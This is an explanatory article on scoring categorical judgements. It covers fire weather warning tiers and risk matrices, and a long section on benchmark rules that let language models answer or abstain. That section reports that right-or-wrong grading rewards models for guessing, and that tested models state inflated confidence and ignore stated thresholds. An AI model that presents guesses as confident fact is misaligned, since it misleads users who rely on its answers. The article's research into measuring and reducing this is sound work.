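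The two systems' total penalties differed by about 2%, which was not statistically significant, but they made opposite errors. Misses accounted for 87% of the automated system's penalty and 49% of the official one. The official forecasts would have scored 7% better if the tier had come from their 66th percentile instead of their 75th, and the automated system would have scored 3% better with its 84th percentile. So the official probabilities were too high around these cut-offs and the automated ones were too low. A consistent score makes it optimal for forecasters to report what they believe, but those beliefs can still be biased, and correcting the bias can improve their scores.

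### Performance measures that reward the wrong tier

Many services judge their warnings with simpler statistics. The *probability of detection* is the share of events that had a warning, and the *false alarm ratio* is the share of warnings that no event followed. A service could achieve a perfect probability of detection by always warning, or minimise false alarms by warning only when certain. Neither statistic makes sense as a target alone, so services often set targets for both. Taggart and colleagues reported in 2022 that the Bureau's annual targets for fire weather warnings were a probability of detection of at least 0.7 and a false alarm ratio of at most 0.4 in each region.

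Targets like these can make the best tier depend on the date. Suppose that late in the year a region has 45 hits, 5 misses and 35 false alarms. Its detection rate is 0.90, well above the target, but its false alarm ratio is 0.44. Eight more hits without another false alarm would bring that ratio just below 0.4, and the region could have 17 more misses in the meantime and still meet the detection target. A forecaster who cares only about the targets should now warn only if she is almost certain of dangerous fire weather. At the start of the year, warning at a probability of about 30% would have been a workable strategy, according to simulations by Taggart and colleagues. They also found that an accurate system meets the targets under a wide range of strategies, which leaves little incentive to improve it.

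The Bureau of Meteorology has since reported other measures, telling a committee of the Victorian parliament that its two fire behaviour indices were 96% and 94% accurate for 2024–25, against a target of 75%. Its *Corporate Plan 2026–27* (2026) sets targets for moisture forecasts to be within 2°C at least 75% of the time and for 95% of fire danger ratings to be on time. The plan lists no detection or false-alarm target for fire weather. Its target for severe weather warnings is also 95% on time, and a warning can be on time even if it is in the wrong tier. According to the Bureau's *Fire Weather Service Level Specification* (2025), it also checks its fire weather warnings against observations in routine reports.

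The *Critical Success Index* combines hits, misses and false alarms into one figure, the number of hits divided by the total of all three. It leaves out the many days on which nobody warned and nothing happened, which makes it popular for rare events. But the probability at which warning pays depends on the forecaster's own record. Let *h* be her hits so far and *n* the total of hits, misses and false alarms. If the next event has probability *p*, warning gives an expected index of

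(h + p)/(n + 1).

Staying silent gives

p × h/(n + 1) + (1 − p) × h/n,

since the index doesn't change if she stays silent and nothing happens. Warning is better when *p* is greater than h/(n + h). With 30 hits, 20 misses and 20 false alarms, this is 30/100, or 30%. A forecaster with this record who has instructions to warn only above 40% therefore raises her expected index by warning at 35%.

Another forecaster, with 45 hits, 5 misses and 5 false alarms, should warn only above 45%, while one with 10 hits, 40 misses and 40 false alarms should warn at anything above 10%. So the less skilful forecasters are, the more readily they should warn to score well on the index. Forecasts are less skilful further ahead, so the index favours a lower threshold for early warnings, but a service that dislikes retracting warnings may want a higher one. For the New South Wales data, Taggart and colleagues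 supposed that retracting an early warning was 15 times as bad as issuing one only at the standard time. The best threshold two days ahead was then 35% for the automated system and 40% for the official forecasts, compared with 25% one day ahead.

The *Gerrity score* belongs to a family that meteorologists call *equitable*, because constant and random forecasts all receive the same expected score. With two tiers, it equals the detection rate minus the share of non-events that had a warning. If events occur at a base rate *r*, each hit is worth an amount proportional to 1/r and each false alarm costs an amount proportional to 1/(1 − r). Warning at probability *p* therefore pays when

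p/r > (1 − p)/(1 − r),

which means whenever *p* exceeds *r*. For a hazard that occurs on 1% of days, a forecaster should warn at 2%, even though 49 out of 50 such warnings would be false alarms. With three tiers, the rule becomes a complicated formula involving base rates that nobody knows until the end of the period.

The *Extremal Dependence Score*, which researchers have used to assess German short-range warnings, has an optimal threshold of zero, so a forecaster does best by always warning. Taggart and colleagues accept that such measures can be useful, for instance for finding signs of skill in a completed record when nobody knows how the forecasters made their decisions. They object to the incentives these measures create, but don't offer evidence that forecasters manipulate their warnings. Under these measures, a forecaster issuing a warning doesn't know what penalty each error will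 carry.

A principal also can't check whether forecasters follow a directive by comparing the numbers of misses and false alarms. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster warns when she thinks the probability of an event is above 50%. On 90 days she puts it at 10%, and on 10 days at 60%. She can expect 9 misses and 4 false alarms, although the two errors are equally bad under her directive.

### Warnings from a risk matrix

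A *risk matrix* combines likelihood with severity. In weather warnings, the columns are levels of severity, the rows are levels of likelihood, and the colour of each cell shows the warning level. The UK Met Office pioneered such matrices for weather more than a decade ago, and services in Indonesia, South Africa and Barbados also use them. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) cites a 2021 account that the Met Office did not verify its impact-based warnings objectively, and reports that a later attempt to do so ran into difficulties.

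In the Met Office matrix, a forecaster ticks one cell. If she thinks moderate damage is likely and severe damage is possible, a single tick cannot record both judgements. Taggart and Wilke ask for more, and their matrix has to satisfy several conditions:

- Each severity column is an event that someone can check afterwards, such as more than 100, 150 or 200 millimetres of rain in a day.
- Each column after the first includes the more severe ones, so "moderate" means moderate or worse. (The first column covers harmless outcomes.)
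- Each row is a stated range of probabilities, and the forecaster chooses a row for every column except the first.
- The first column and the bottom row mean no warning, and the warning level never falls as severity or likelihood rises.

The service then issues the highest warning level among the chosen cells.

The second condition prevents a higher chance of at least moderate rain from producing a lower warning. Suppose "moderate", "severe" and "extreme" are mutually exclusive, and any probability below 10% counts as "unlikely". A forecaster who gives each category 9% issues no warning, although she sees a 27% chance of at least moderate rain. Another forecaster, who gives moderate rain 11% and the other categories zero, issues a yellow warning. The condition on the bottom row matters because the Met Office matrix colours some "unlikely" cells yellow. Since severe weather is always at least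 "unlikely", applying the matrix literally would mean a permanent warning. Taggart and Wilke note that the Met Office does not do this.

Consistent scoring requires checkable events, numerical probability ranges and an answer for every column. Each column is then a yes-or-no event with tiers of likelihood, and the service scores it in the same way as the lightning forecasts, with a weight for each threshold. The *risk matrix score* is the sum of these scores over all columns and thresholds. It would remain consistent even if the columns were not nested or the colours were in a strange order, but the warnings would make less sense.

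Taggart and Wilke argue, without a formal proof, that essentially every consistent score has this form. Multiplying likelihood by severity, as many organisations do with risk matrices, does not produce a score of this form.

Their flood example shows why the service needs the separate answers and not just the colour. In an imaginary town, the river floods a causeway above 3 metres, closes a school above 4 metres and cuts off a third of the town above 6 metres. Residents consider a miss as bad as a false alarm at the first level, three times as bad at the second and four times as bad at the third. These ratios determine the probability thresholds. Residents also rate the importance of the three decisions in the ratio 1:3:10.

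| River height | Warning level | Probability threshold | Weight | Penalty for a miss | Penalty for a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 3 m | Yellow | 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Above 4 m | Orange | 25% | 3 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| Above 6 m | Red | 20% | 10 | 8.00 | 2.00 |

A forecaster who gives the three heights probabilities of 60%, 23% and 21% should answer "yes", "no" and "yes", so the town gets a red warning. If the last probability falls to 19%, the warning drops to yellow, skipping orange. Red borders both orange and yellow at the same 20% threshold, while the boundary between orange and yellow depends on a different probability. This is the flowchart problem from the discussion of categories that cannot be elicited. No payment based on the colour alone can solve it, but paying for the three answers separately does. If the probability thresholds stayed level or rose with severity,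 the colour would determine all three answers, and paying for the colour alone would be enough.

A service that cares only about the final colour can give zero weight to every threshold that doesn't affect it, as in the flood table. Taggart and Wilke call the result the *warning score*. They compared it with the full risk matrix score by simulating a million days of temperatures and warnings for dangerous heat. All six simulated forecasters knew the climate, but they differed in what else they knew and whether they followed the directive. Lower scores are better.

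| Forecaster | Risk matrix score | Warning score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only the climate, so never warns | 0.4178 | 0.2267 |
| Also knows the seasonal conditions | 0.1882 | 0.0984 |
| Also knows the large-scale weather | **0.0658** | **0.0333** |
| Same knowledge, but warns too readily | 0.0689 | 0.0350 |
| Same knowledge, but warns too rarely | 0.0693 | 0.0352 |
| Same knowledge and colours, but picks wrong cells | 0.2175 | **0.0333** |

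The last forecaster deliberately chose the wrong likelihood whenever another cell had the same colour. The warning score did not penalise this, because it elicits those likelihoods only weakly. *The Risk Matrix Score*, a tutorial for the open-source Python package `scores`, reproduces a smaller version of the experiment.

Forecasters who ignored the directive and warned too readily or too rarely received a penalty only about 5% higher, though they had moved their probability thresholds by 5 to 10 percentage points. The increase was small because such a misreport changes the tier only when the forecaster's belief lies close to a threshold, where the expected loss is small. Not knowing the large-scale weather nearly tripled the penalty. A consistent score therefore gives forecasters a much stronger reason to become better informed than to stop shading their warnings slightly. A 5% difference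 would also be hard to detect with the few severe events a real service sees in a year.

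## Scores that let an AI system answer or abstain

A language model that is unsure of a fact can guess or say "I don't know". This choice is a categorical judgement much like a two-tier warning, except that the event is that the model's own answer is right. It is easy to score on a *benchmark*, a standard set of test questions with an answer key, because nobody has to wait for the outcome.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to reduce *hallucinations*, which are plausible falsehoods that a model presents as fact. Benchmark questions would state a threshold *t* and a scoring rule based on it. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

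### The rule and its cells

Suppose a model's best answer has probability *p* of being right, by the model's own estimate. Its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when *p* is above *t*.

| Threshold | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
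| 75% | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The preprint mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold. A penalty of 2 puts the threshold at two thirds, so a model that is 70% sure has an expected gain of 0.1 from answering, although the instructions tell it to abstain. The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives the correct penalty of 3.

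The *Nature* version also describes the score differently. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and abstaining earns *t*, so if *t* is 0.75, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. Subtracting *t* from every entry gives 1 − *t* for a right answer, −*t* for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and dividing these by 1 − *t* gives the original rule. Neither step changes the incentives, so all three versions set the same threshold.

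The three rules differ in boundary weight, which is 1/(1 − *t*) in the original rule and 1 in the other two. Under the original rule, answering at a confidence ten points below the threshold lowers the expected score by 0.2 when *t* is 50%, but by 1.0 when *t* is 90%. Averaging the original rule's scores over several thresholds therefore gives the strict thresholds much more influence.

With three possible answers, each answer's cell occupies a corner of the triangle and "I don't know" occupies the middle, as in the repaired "confident or unsure" question. Lowering the threshold enlarges the corner cells until, at 50%, they touch at the midpoints of the sides. Below 50%, the answer cells border one another and "I don't know" shrinks to a triangle around the centre. It vanishes below one third, because some answer always has at least that probability. Likewise, on a four-option multiple-choice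 test, abstaining is never worthwhile if the threshold is below 25%.

The scorer never needs to know whether a withheld answer would have been right, because abstaining earns the same amount either way.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". This is the rule with a threshold of zero, and under it abstaining is never the best choice, however uncertain the model is. Kalai and colleagues prove this from the fact that the list of plausible replies is finite and contains a right one. The model must therefore give at least one reply a positive probability of being right. That reply has a positive expected score, while abstaining always scores zero.

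In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies on a ten-point scale, and under its instructions an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair reply with factual errors.

Results for two OpenAI models show how this can affect a ranking. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but per hundred questions it gave 4.6 more right answers and 56 more wrong ones, so it leads only if the penalty for an error is less than about 0.08 of the credit for a right answer. When both models were instructed never to abstain, GPT-5-mini was more accurate, by 21.8% to 20.2%.

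### A rule in the prompt and a reward in training

A proper score makes honesty optimal for a respondent who maximises the score. Writing the score into a prompt does not turn a language model into such a respondent, because the model's parameters stay the same whether its reply earns a point or loses nine. Whether the rule affects its replies at all depends on how well its earlier training taught it to follow such instructions.

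The score has a different role in *reinforcement learning*, where it is the reward that training is designed to maximise. A training program samples replies from the model, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. A short or badly designed training run may still end far from the maximum. An experiment in which models ignore a stated threshold is therefore weak evidence about what the same score would do as a reward.

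A benchmark's scoring rule can also shape a model indirectly, even if the model is never exposed to the rule, because developers choose data, methods and models partly by their benchmark results. Kalai and colleagues base their account of hallucination largely on this influence, but they don't measure how strong it is.

### Models that read the rule in a prompt

Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, with thresholds of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%. All four abstained more often as the threshold rose. At 50%, their average scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.46 points per question. At 75% and 90%, all four scored below zero, which is worse than they would have scored by never answering.

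Other models answered almost every question, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with penalties from 0.1 to 100, which correspond to confidence thresholds for answering from 9% to 99%. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The models' stated confidence also barely changed with the penalty.

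The prompts may partly explain why these results differ from the SimpleQA results. Kalai and colleagues stated the threshold, whereas Wang and colleagues gave only the penalty and left the model to work out the threshold. Wang and colleagues' prompt also asked for the model's "best answer", which conflicts with abstaining. In a second version, they told the models to use their confidence and to abstain if it was too low, but this had almost no effect.

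*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) is the most detailed test of wording. Moon tested 12 versions of four openly published models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from successive stages of their training, and some larger models for comparison. The prompt stated the rule in the form that gives credit for abstaining. Half of the conditions added an instruction to reply with only the answer or "I abstain". This table shows how often the models abstained on 500 factual questions.

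| Model | No extra line, 50% | 75% | 90% | With extra line, 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 | 24% | 20% | 19% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B, released version | 80% | 70% | 68% | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 17% | 19% | 63% | 66% | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 16% | 14% | 38% | 40% | 41% |

At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point, so the 91% doesn't show that the models were being careful about a demanding threshold. Without the line, the same increase in the threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points. When the prompt contained no scoring rule, the line still raised abstention from 4% to 54%.

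Moon also summarises two related experiments. In I-CALM, a 2026 study by Zong and colleagues, the choice to answer depended much more on the reward for abstaining than on the penalty for errors. A respondent that maximises its score would respond to the two only through the confidence threshold they imply. In a 2026 study of whether confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues found that large models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but did not switch between answering and abstaining at that threshold. GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

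### Why the models miss the threshold

A model may score poorly under the rule because it misjudges how often it is right, because it judges this well but fails to compare its confidence with the threshold, or because it reacts to the wording of the prompt rather than to the stakes. Any of these can produce a high or low rate of abstention, so telling them apart takes a more specific test.

In one such test, Wang and colleagues applied the threshold outside the model, calculating what each model would have scored if it had answered only when its stated confidence reached the threshold *t*. The results below are for Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, on the scale where a right answer earns 1 − *t*, a wrong one loses *t* and abstaining earns zero.

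| Model | Average stated confidence | Score from its own decisions | Score with the threshold applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning version | 94% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

Applying the threshold raised every model's score by between 0.31 and 0.69. Wang and colleagues emphasise how much the models lost by not acting on their stated confidence. But all ten models still scored below zero with the threshold, so always abstaining would have been better. Their stated confidence was far too high on these questions, and a model that followed it would still have made heavily penalised errors.

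On GPQA Diamond, the stated confidence was more accurate. Averaged over all penalties, nine of the ten models scored above zero when they decided for themselves whether to answer, and applying the confidence threshold raised those nine scores by 0.02 to 0.11. How much of the failure comes from inaccurate confidence therefore depends on the questions as well as the model.

Measuring whether a model's choices match its stated confidence can hide overconfidence. The reasoning version of Qwen3-Next made the choice its stated confidence called for on 49% of the hard questions, compared with 19% for GPT-5-nano. This was largely because it was so overconfident that its stated confidence often favoured answering, and it scored lower than GPT-5-nano.

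Moon's experiments test the other explanations more directly. If a model's confidence in an answer does not depend on the stated threshold, a model that follows the rule and abstains at 75% must also abstain at 90%. Without the extra line, models broke this pattern somewhere across five thresholds on between 1% and 40% of questions, depending on the model. No fixed level of confidence, accurate or not, can explain those decisions. The experiments cannot rule out that stating a threshold changes the model's confidence.

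With the extra line such reversals were rare, so the steady abstention rate of about 90% could come from a model that follows the rule but has very low confidence. For the released OLMo 3, this explanation would require confidence below 50% on 483 of the 500 questions. When it had to guess, it answered 32% of those 483 correctly. Low confidence would therefore be reasonable on most of them, but not on nearly all.

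Moon also tested the models without requiring them to estimate their own accuracy. The prompt showed a model its earlier answer, stated the chance that it was correct, gave the scoring rule and asked whether to submit the answer or abstain. If the stated chance is 70%, the model should submit at a threshold of 50% and abstain at a threshold of 90%. If the chance is 95%, it should submit at both. Moon combined such cases into a measure that equals 1 for a model that follows the rule exactly and 0 for one that ignores the threshold. The 12 versions averaged 0.037.

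This suggests that the models failed to apply the threshold even when they did not have to estimate anything. The evidence is clearest for OLMo 3, whose decisions depended mostly on the probability in the prompt. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave about as much weight to their own assessment of the answer, so they may not have treated that probability as given. When the prompt left out the question and answer and described only an abstract quiz, the average rose to 0.182, so the models could apply the rule somewhat better in isolation.

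Passing this test did not guarantee good decisions elsewhere. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31 on a smaller set of 20 questions, well above the other models. But raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed their abstention rates on real questions by only about three points, as the table of abstention rates shows.

Wording has the clearest effect, because Moon varied it while keeping the threshold at 75%. Abstention was 24% when the prompt described the same rule as a penalty of 3 points, 35% and 10% under two paraphrases, and 55% when the prompt just gave the model permission to say "I don't know". An instruction to keep the reply short lowered it to 9%. A respondent who cared only about the score would have made the same decisions under the original wording, the penalty wording and the two paraphrases.

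Confidence may still affect whether a model abstains. Moon reports that Kumaran and colleagues found that confidence predicts abstention and that changing one model's confidence changed its abstention. A model's abstention can depend on its confidence without depending on the threshold it should compare that confidence with.

### Leaving the threshold to a separate program

If models have useful information about their accuracy but apply the threshold badly, a developer can apply the threshold for them. Moon asked each model whether its own proposed answer was correct and recorded the probability it gave to "true". These probabilities are often too high, so Moon used questions with known answers to correct them. A simple program then released an answer only if the corrected probability exceeded the threshold.

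Scores here are relative to always abstaining, which therefore scores 0. As before, a right answer scores 1 − t and a wrong one scores −t. "Perfect selection" is the score for releasing every right answer and no wrong ones.

| Threshold | Answered with the extra line | Score | Answered with the program | Score | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 0.025 | 46% | 0.092 | 0.237 |
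| 75% | 9% | 0.008 | 17% | 0.012 | 0.119 |
| 90% | 8% | −0.005 | 4% | 0.001 | 0.047 |

The program necessarily answered fewer questions as the threshold rose. Its advantage in score was clear at 50%, uncertain at 75% and tiny at 90%. The comparison also favours the program, because its correction came from other questions in the same set. When Moon instead fitted the correction on familiar facts from TriviaQA (trivia questions) and used it on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, the program became too confident about the obscure ones. At the 75% threshold, it answered 29% of questions and scored worse than always abstaining.

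### Training with the score

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, used the score as a reward. They trained Qwen3-14B on factual questions at thresholds t of 60%, 75% and 90%, with a reward of 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong answer and 0 for abstaining. They then tested it at new thresholds of 65% and 85%. Because this version of the score has a boundary weight of 1 at every threshold, the strict thresholds did not dominate the total.

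They compared four variants of the training. In one, the reward used the threshold in the prompt. In another, the prompts were the same but the reward always used a 75% threshold. The best policy under that fixed reward is to ignore the threshold in the prompt, so a clear advantage for the matching reward would have suggested that the model had learned to use the threshold. The other comparisons varied how many sampled replies the program scored together, and whether each question appeared with one threshold or with several. None of the changes produced a consistent gain. Each run used only 504 questions and 252 updates, so the result is inconclusive about whether training can work.

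Terven and colleagues had more success with a separate answer selector. They left the model that writes the answers unchanged and trained a second version of it to estimate whether an answer is right. On TriviaQA, the selector released answers to 30.9% of questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. A filter based on the original model's corrected confidence released answers to 20.2% of questions, and 23.0% of those were wrong. Lowering the threshold alone could not have produced this improvement, which requires better information about which answers are right. On a second dataset, NQ-Open, the selector still beat the filter but scored lower than always abstaining, much like Moon's program when the questions changed.

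Moon tried *supervised* training instead, in which the model copies example replies and receives no reward. The example replies for OLMo 3 answered or abstained according to corrected probabilities, at thresholds of 50% and 90%. The trained model then answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, a more lenient threshold that was not in its training. Adding a request for a short reply raised the share it answered at 75% from 1% to over 90%. In a single run with four training thresholds instead of two, the model answered less often as the threshold rose, as it should, with 64% answered at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But asking for a short reply still made it stop abstaining. Qwen2.5-7B did better with the original two training thresholds. At 75%, which was not one of them, it scored higher than it would have by always abstaining, though this too was a single run.

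Other attempts at reinforcement learning have had mixed results. Moon reports that training in one 2025 study left the model's decisions insensitive to the stated threshold. In another study, a single model trained on several penalties responded only weakly to them, but models trained for one penalty each did better than an external threshold when the penalty was high. It may be easier to train a model for one fixed threshold than to teach it to follow any threshold given in a prompt. Terven and colleagues also describe work by Jha and colleagues that varied the reward for abstaining but was limited by how well the model explored alternatives in open-ended tasks.

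Such trouble may arise partly from how training programs use rewards. Terven and colleagues judged each sampled reply against the average reward of the others in its group. If all eight replies abstain, each earns zero and matches that average, so the program learns nothing from the question. A model that starts to abstain on nearly everything may then stop receiving the signals that would teach it to answer again. Moon cites a 2026 study by Che and colleagues in which training did lead to a model that always abstained.

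### Confidence targets in benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues want the benchmarks that developers already care about to state thresholds, which they call *confidence targets*. A model that does well on specialised hallucination tests can still lose points on the many prominent benchmarks that reward guessing.

Stating the confidence threshold in the question also means that one model can score best at every threshold, by answering whenever its confidence is high enough. If the penalty for errors is hidden, a model that often abstains does best when the penalty is high, and one that rarely abstains does best when it is low, so the ranking depends on the penalty chosen. The exact thresholds matter less when they are stated, and Kalai and colleagues suggest they could even be random. They also point to exams for people that have announced a penalty for wrong answers, such as India's JEE and earlier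 versions of the American SAT.

The experiment in *Nature* tested whether stated thresholds would favour a method for reducing hallucinations. The method generates two answers and abstains if they disagree. When the prompt didn't mention scoring, the method lowered the accuracy of all four models, for example from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. With a stated threshold of 50%, it raised every model's score, from 0.46 to 0.55 for Gemini and from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5. At a threshold of zero, Kalai and colleagues replaced abstention with a prompt to pick the better of the two answers, and this version also helped. The experiment shows that the new scores would reward such a method, but not whether developers would respond by building models that hallucinate less.

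One objection is that people who use language models rarely state a threshold, so a model could learn to abstain correctly in exams and still guess in ordinary conversation. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that questions without a stated rule are closer to real use, and that a benchmark could instead test whether a model can infer how serious an error would be.

A single confidence threshold treats all errors alike, but setting a different threshold for each answer can partly fix this. Suppose a model is asked whether a mushroom is edible. "Edible" could earn 0.05 points if right and lose 0.95 if wrong, while "poisonous" earns 0.40 if right and loses 0.60 if wrong, and abstaining earns nothing. The model should then say "edible" only above 95% confidence and "poisonous" only above 60%. Hedged replies such as "probably, but check" are harder to include because they would need their own categories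 or a stated probability.

Strict thresholds also make a benchmark sensitive to grading errors. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects 3% of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one. A model that is 92% sure of its answer then has an 89% chance of receiving credit, so at a threshold of 90% it does better to abstain. In Moon's audit, the main grader agreed with human-checked labels on 97.1% of a random sample of 240 replies, which is good by most standards but still means an error rate of about 3%.

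A benchmark that states its scoring rule measures both how well a model follows instructions and how well it assesses its own limits, and a single total score mixes the two. Moon recommends reporting how often a model abstains, whether its decisions change with the threshold, and which questions it answers. Checking for changes across thresholds would have identified the models that abstained on nine questions in ten at every threshold.

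## Risk aversion, outside stakes and verdicts that change the outcome

The payments described so far make honesty optimal for a respondent who maximises expected money, assigns a single probability to each outcome and has no stake in her answer beyond the payment, provided that her answer does not affect the outcome. If any of these assumptions fails, the belief at which she changes her answer can differ from the principal's threshold, and in some cases the payments no longer reward honesty at all.

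Suppose again that "high" means a probability above 10%. "Low" pays $100 whatever happens, and "high" pays $1,000 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. This is the earlier two-tier payment with a boundary weight of $1,000 and a flat $100 added.

### Risk aversion

A risk-neutral evaluator answers "high" when $1,000 × *p* is more than $100. A risk-averse evaluator values each extra dollar less than the one before. Economists describe her with a utility function *u* that rises more and more slowly, and assume that she maximises expected utility. If u(0) is zero, "high" gives her p × u(1000) and "low" gives her u(100), so she changes her answer at

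p = u(100)/u(1000).

The threshold is 10% if her utility is linear in money. If she is risk-averse, $100 is worth more than a tenth as much to her as $1,000, so the threshold is higher.

*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) uses exponential utility, where a single number θ measures risk aversion. With θ at 0.001 per dollar, the evaluator values an even chance of $1,000 at about $380. Her threshold is then 15%, so she answers "low" if she puts the risk at 12%.

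The principal could instead make "high" the safe answer by paying $900 for it whether or not the event happens. "Low" would then pay $1,000 if the event does not happen and nothing if it does. The payments in the two schemes differ by an amount that depends only on the outcome, not on the verdict, so a risk-neutral evaluator still switches at 10%. But the risk-averse evaluator's threshold falls from 15% to 6%. So even a principal who cannot measure risk aversion can choose the direction in which it distorts the verdicts.

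Risk aversion also widens any middle category that pays a fixed amount, as "I don't know" does. Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, gives the example of choosing between a $100 bet on an event, a $100 bet against it and $75 for certain. A risk-neutral person takes the $75 when she thinks the event's probability is between 25% and 75%. A risk-averse person takes it over a wider range, and someone who likes risk enough never takes it.

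If the principal knows the evaluator's utility function, she can adjust the payments to correct for risk aversion. To the evaluator with θ at 0.001, a 10% chance of $1,000 is worth $65, so paying $65 for "low" instead of $100 returns the evaluator's threshold to 10%. Liu and Saona prove that payments are proper for exponential utility only if their utilities, −e^(−θs) for a payment *s*, form a proper scoring rule in the ordinary sense. However, the correction fits only one degree of risk aversion. A risk-neutral evaluator offered $65 for "low" would answer "high" at any belief above 6.5%.

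For yes-or-no events, 50% is the only threshold that a cash payment can keep the same for every degree of risk aversion. This follows from Liu and Saona's theorem about scores for reported probabilities. An extremely risk-averse evaluator cares almost only about the worst payment she could receive. If one answer had a better worst payment than the other, she would give it at nearly every belief, so the worst payments must be equal to keep the threshold fixed. She then prefers the answer that is less likely to bring the worst payment. If "high" brings it when the event does not happen and "low" brings it when the event does, she switches at 50%.

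A simple remedy is to use small payments, over which most utility functions are nearly linear. If the principal divides the payments by ten, the evaluator's threshold falls from 15% to 10.5%. But an evaluator with a belief of 20% then loses only $10 in expected payment by answering "low", instead of $100.

Paying the evaluator in lottery tickets removes her utility function, *u*, from the comparison. "High" earns a ticket that wins $1,000 if the event happens, and "low" earns a ticket with a 10% chance of winning $1,000. If *p* is her probability that the event happens, she compares *p* × *u*(1000) with 10% × *u*(1000), so she switches from "low" to "high" at *p* = 10% whatever the shape of *u*.

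Tickets can also replace money in the Brier score, so that a better score means a better chance of the prize. This requires the further assumption that respondents multiply their own beliefs by the stated odds. Healy describes the experimental evidence for that assumption as "pretty negative", except in experiments on scoring rules. The two-tier ticket does not need it. In Healy's framework, believing that an event is 20% likely means being indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and having a 20% chance of the same prize.

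When there are several tiers, the principal can use what experimenters call a *price list*. After the evaluator reports a tier, the principal draws one threshold at random. If the reported tier lies above that threshold, the evaluator gets the ticket on the event. Otherwise the evaluator gets a ticket that wins with a probability equal to the threshold. Reporting the wrong tier gives the evaluator the worse ticket at some thresholds and never a better one. The probability of drawing each threshold replaces that boundary's weight, so the principal can still decide which boundaries matter most.

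Risk aversion also changes how much an evaluator will spend on investigating. Liu and Saona look for the payment rule, within fixed limits, that makes a given investigation most valuable to her. For a yes-or-no event, one such rule has two tiers, with the threshold at her initial belief. In their example, a test moves a belief of 50% to either 25% or 75%, and a correct prediction pays one unit. The test is worth 0.25 units to a risk-neutral evaluator, about 0.26 to a moderately risk-averse one and almost nothing to an extremely risk-averse one.

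### Beliefs that are ranges

Suppose an evaluator cannot give a single probability for the risk, only a range of 5% to 20%. Then "high" is worth between $50 and $200 in expectation, and "low" is worth $100, so neither answer is better at every probability in her range.

Her answer depends on how she deals with the ambiguity. If she guards against the worst case, she answers "low", because "low" is worth $100 for certain and "high" could be worth only $50. But if the principal instead makes "high" the safe answer, at $900, she answers "high", because "low" is then worth between $800 and $950. If she uses the middle of her range, 12.5%, she answers "high" under both schemes.

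Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, study respondents who want to report the whole range. Several earlier papers had proved that no fixed score can be strictly proper for such beliefs. Singh and colleagues attribute this largely to the respondent's indecision, and they propose that the principal help resolve it by announcing how she will turn a range into a decision. For the two tiers, the principal might announce that she will act on the top of the range. The evaluator then treats 20% as her own belief and answers "high", regardless of which answer is safe. This works only if the evaluator is willing to value her own payments by the announced rule.

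A respondent who knows the rule can also leave out whatever the rule doesn't use. If only the top of the range counts, she can report 20% alone and score just as well. Singh and colleagues therefore have the principal announce only the probability of using each rule, and show that a suitably randomised score is strictly proper for ranges. If the principal might use either end of the range, the respondent has a reason to report both ends correctly.

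### Outside stakes

An evaluator may gain from a particular verdict, for example because her employer wants to release the model. Suppose "low" brings her a benefit worth *b* in addition to the payment. "High" pays w(p − t) more than "low" in expectation, where *w* is the boundary weight, so she answers "high" only if w(p − t) is greater than *b*, which means

p > t + b/w.

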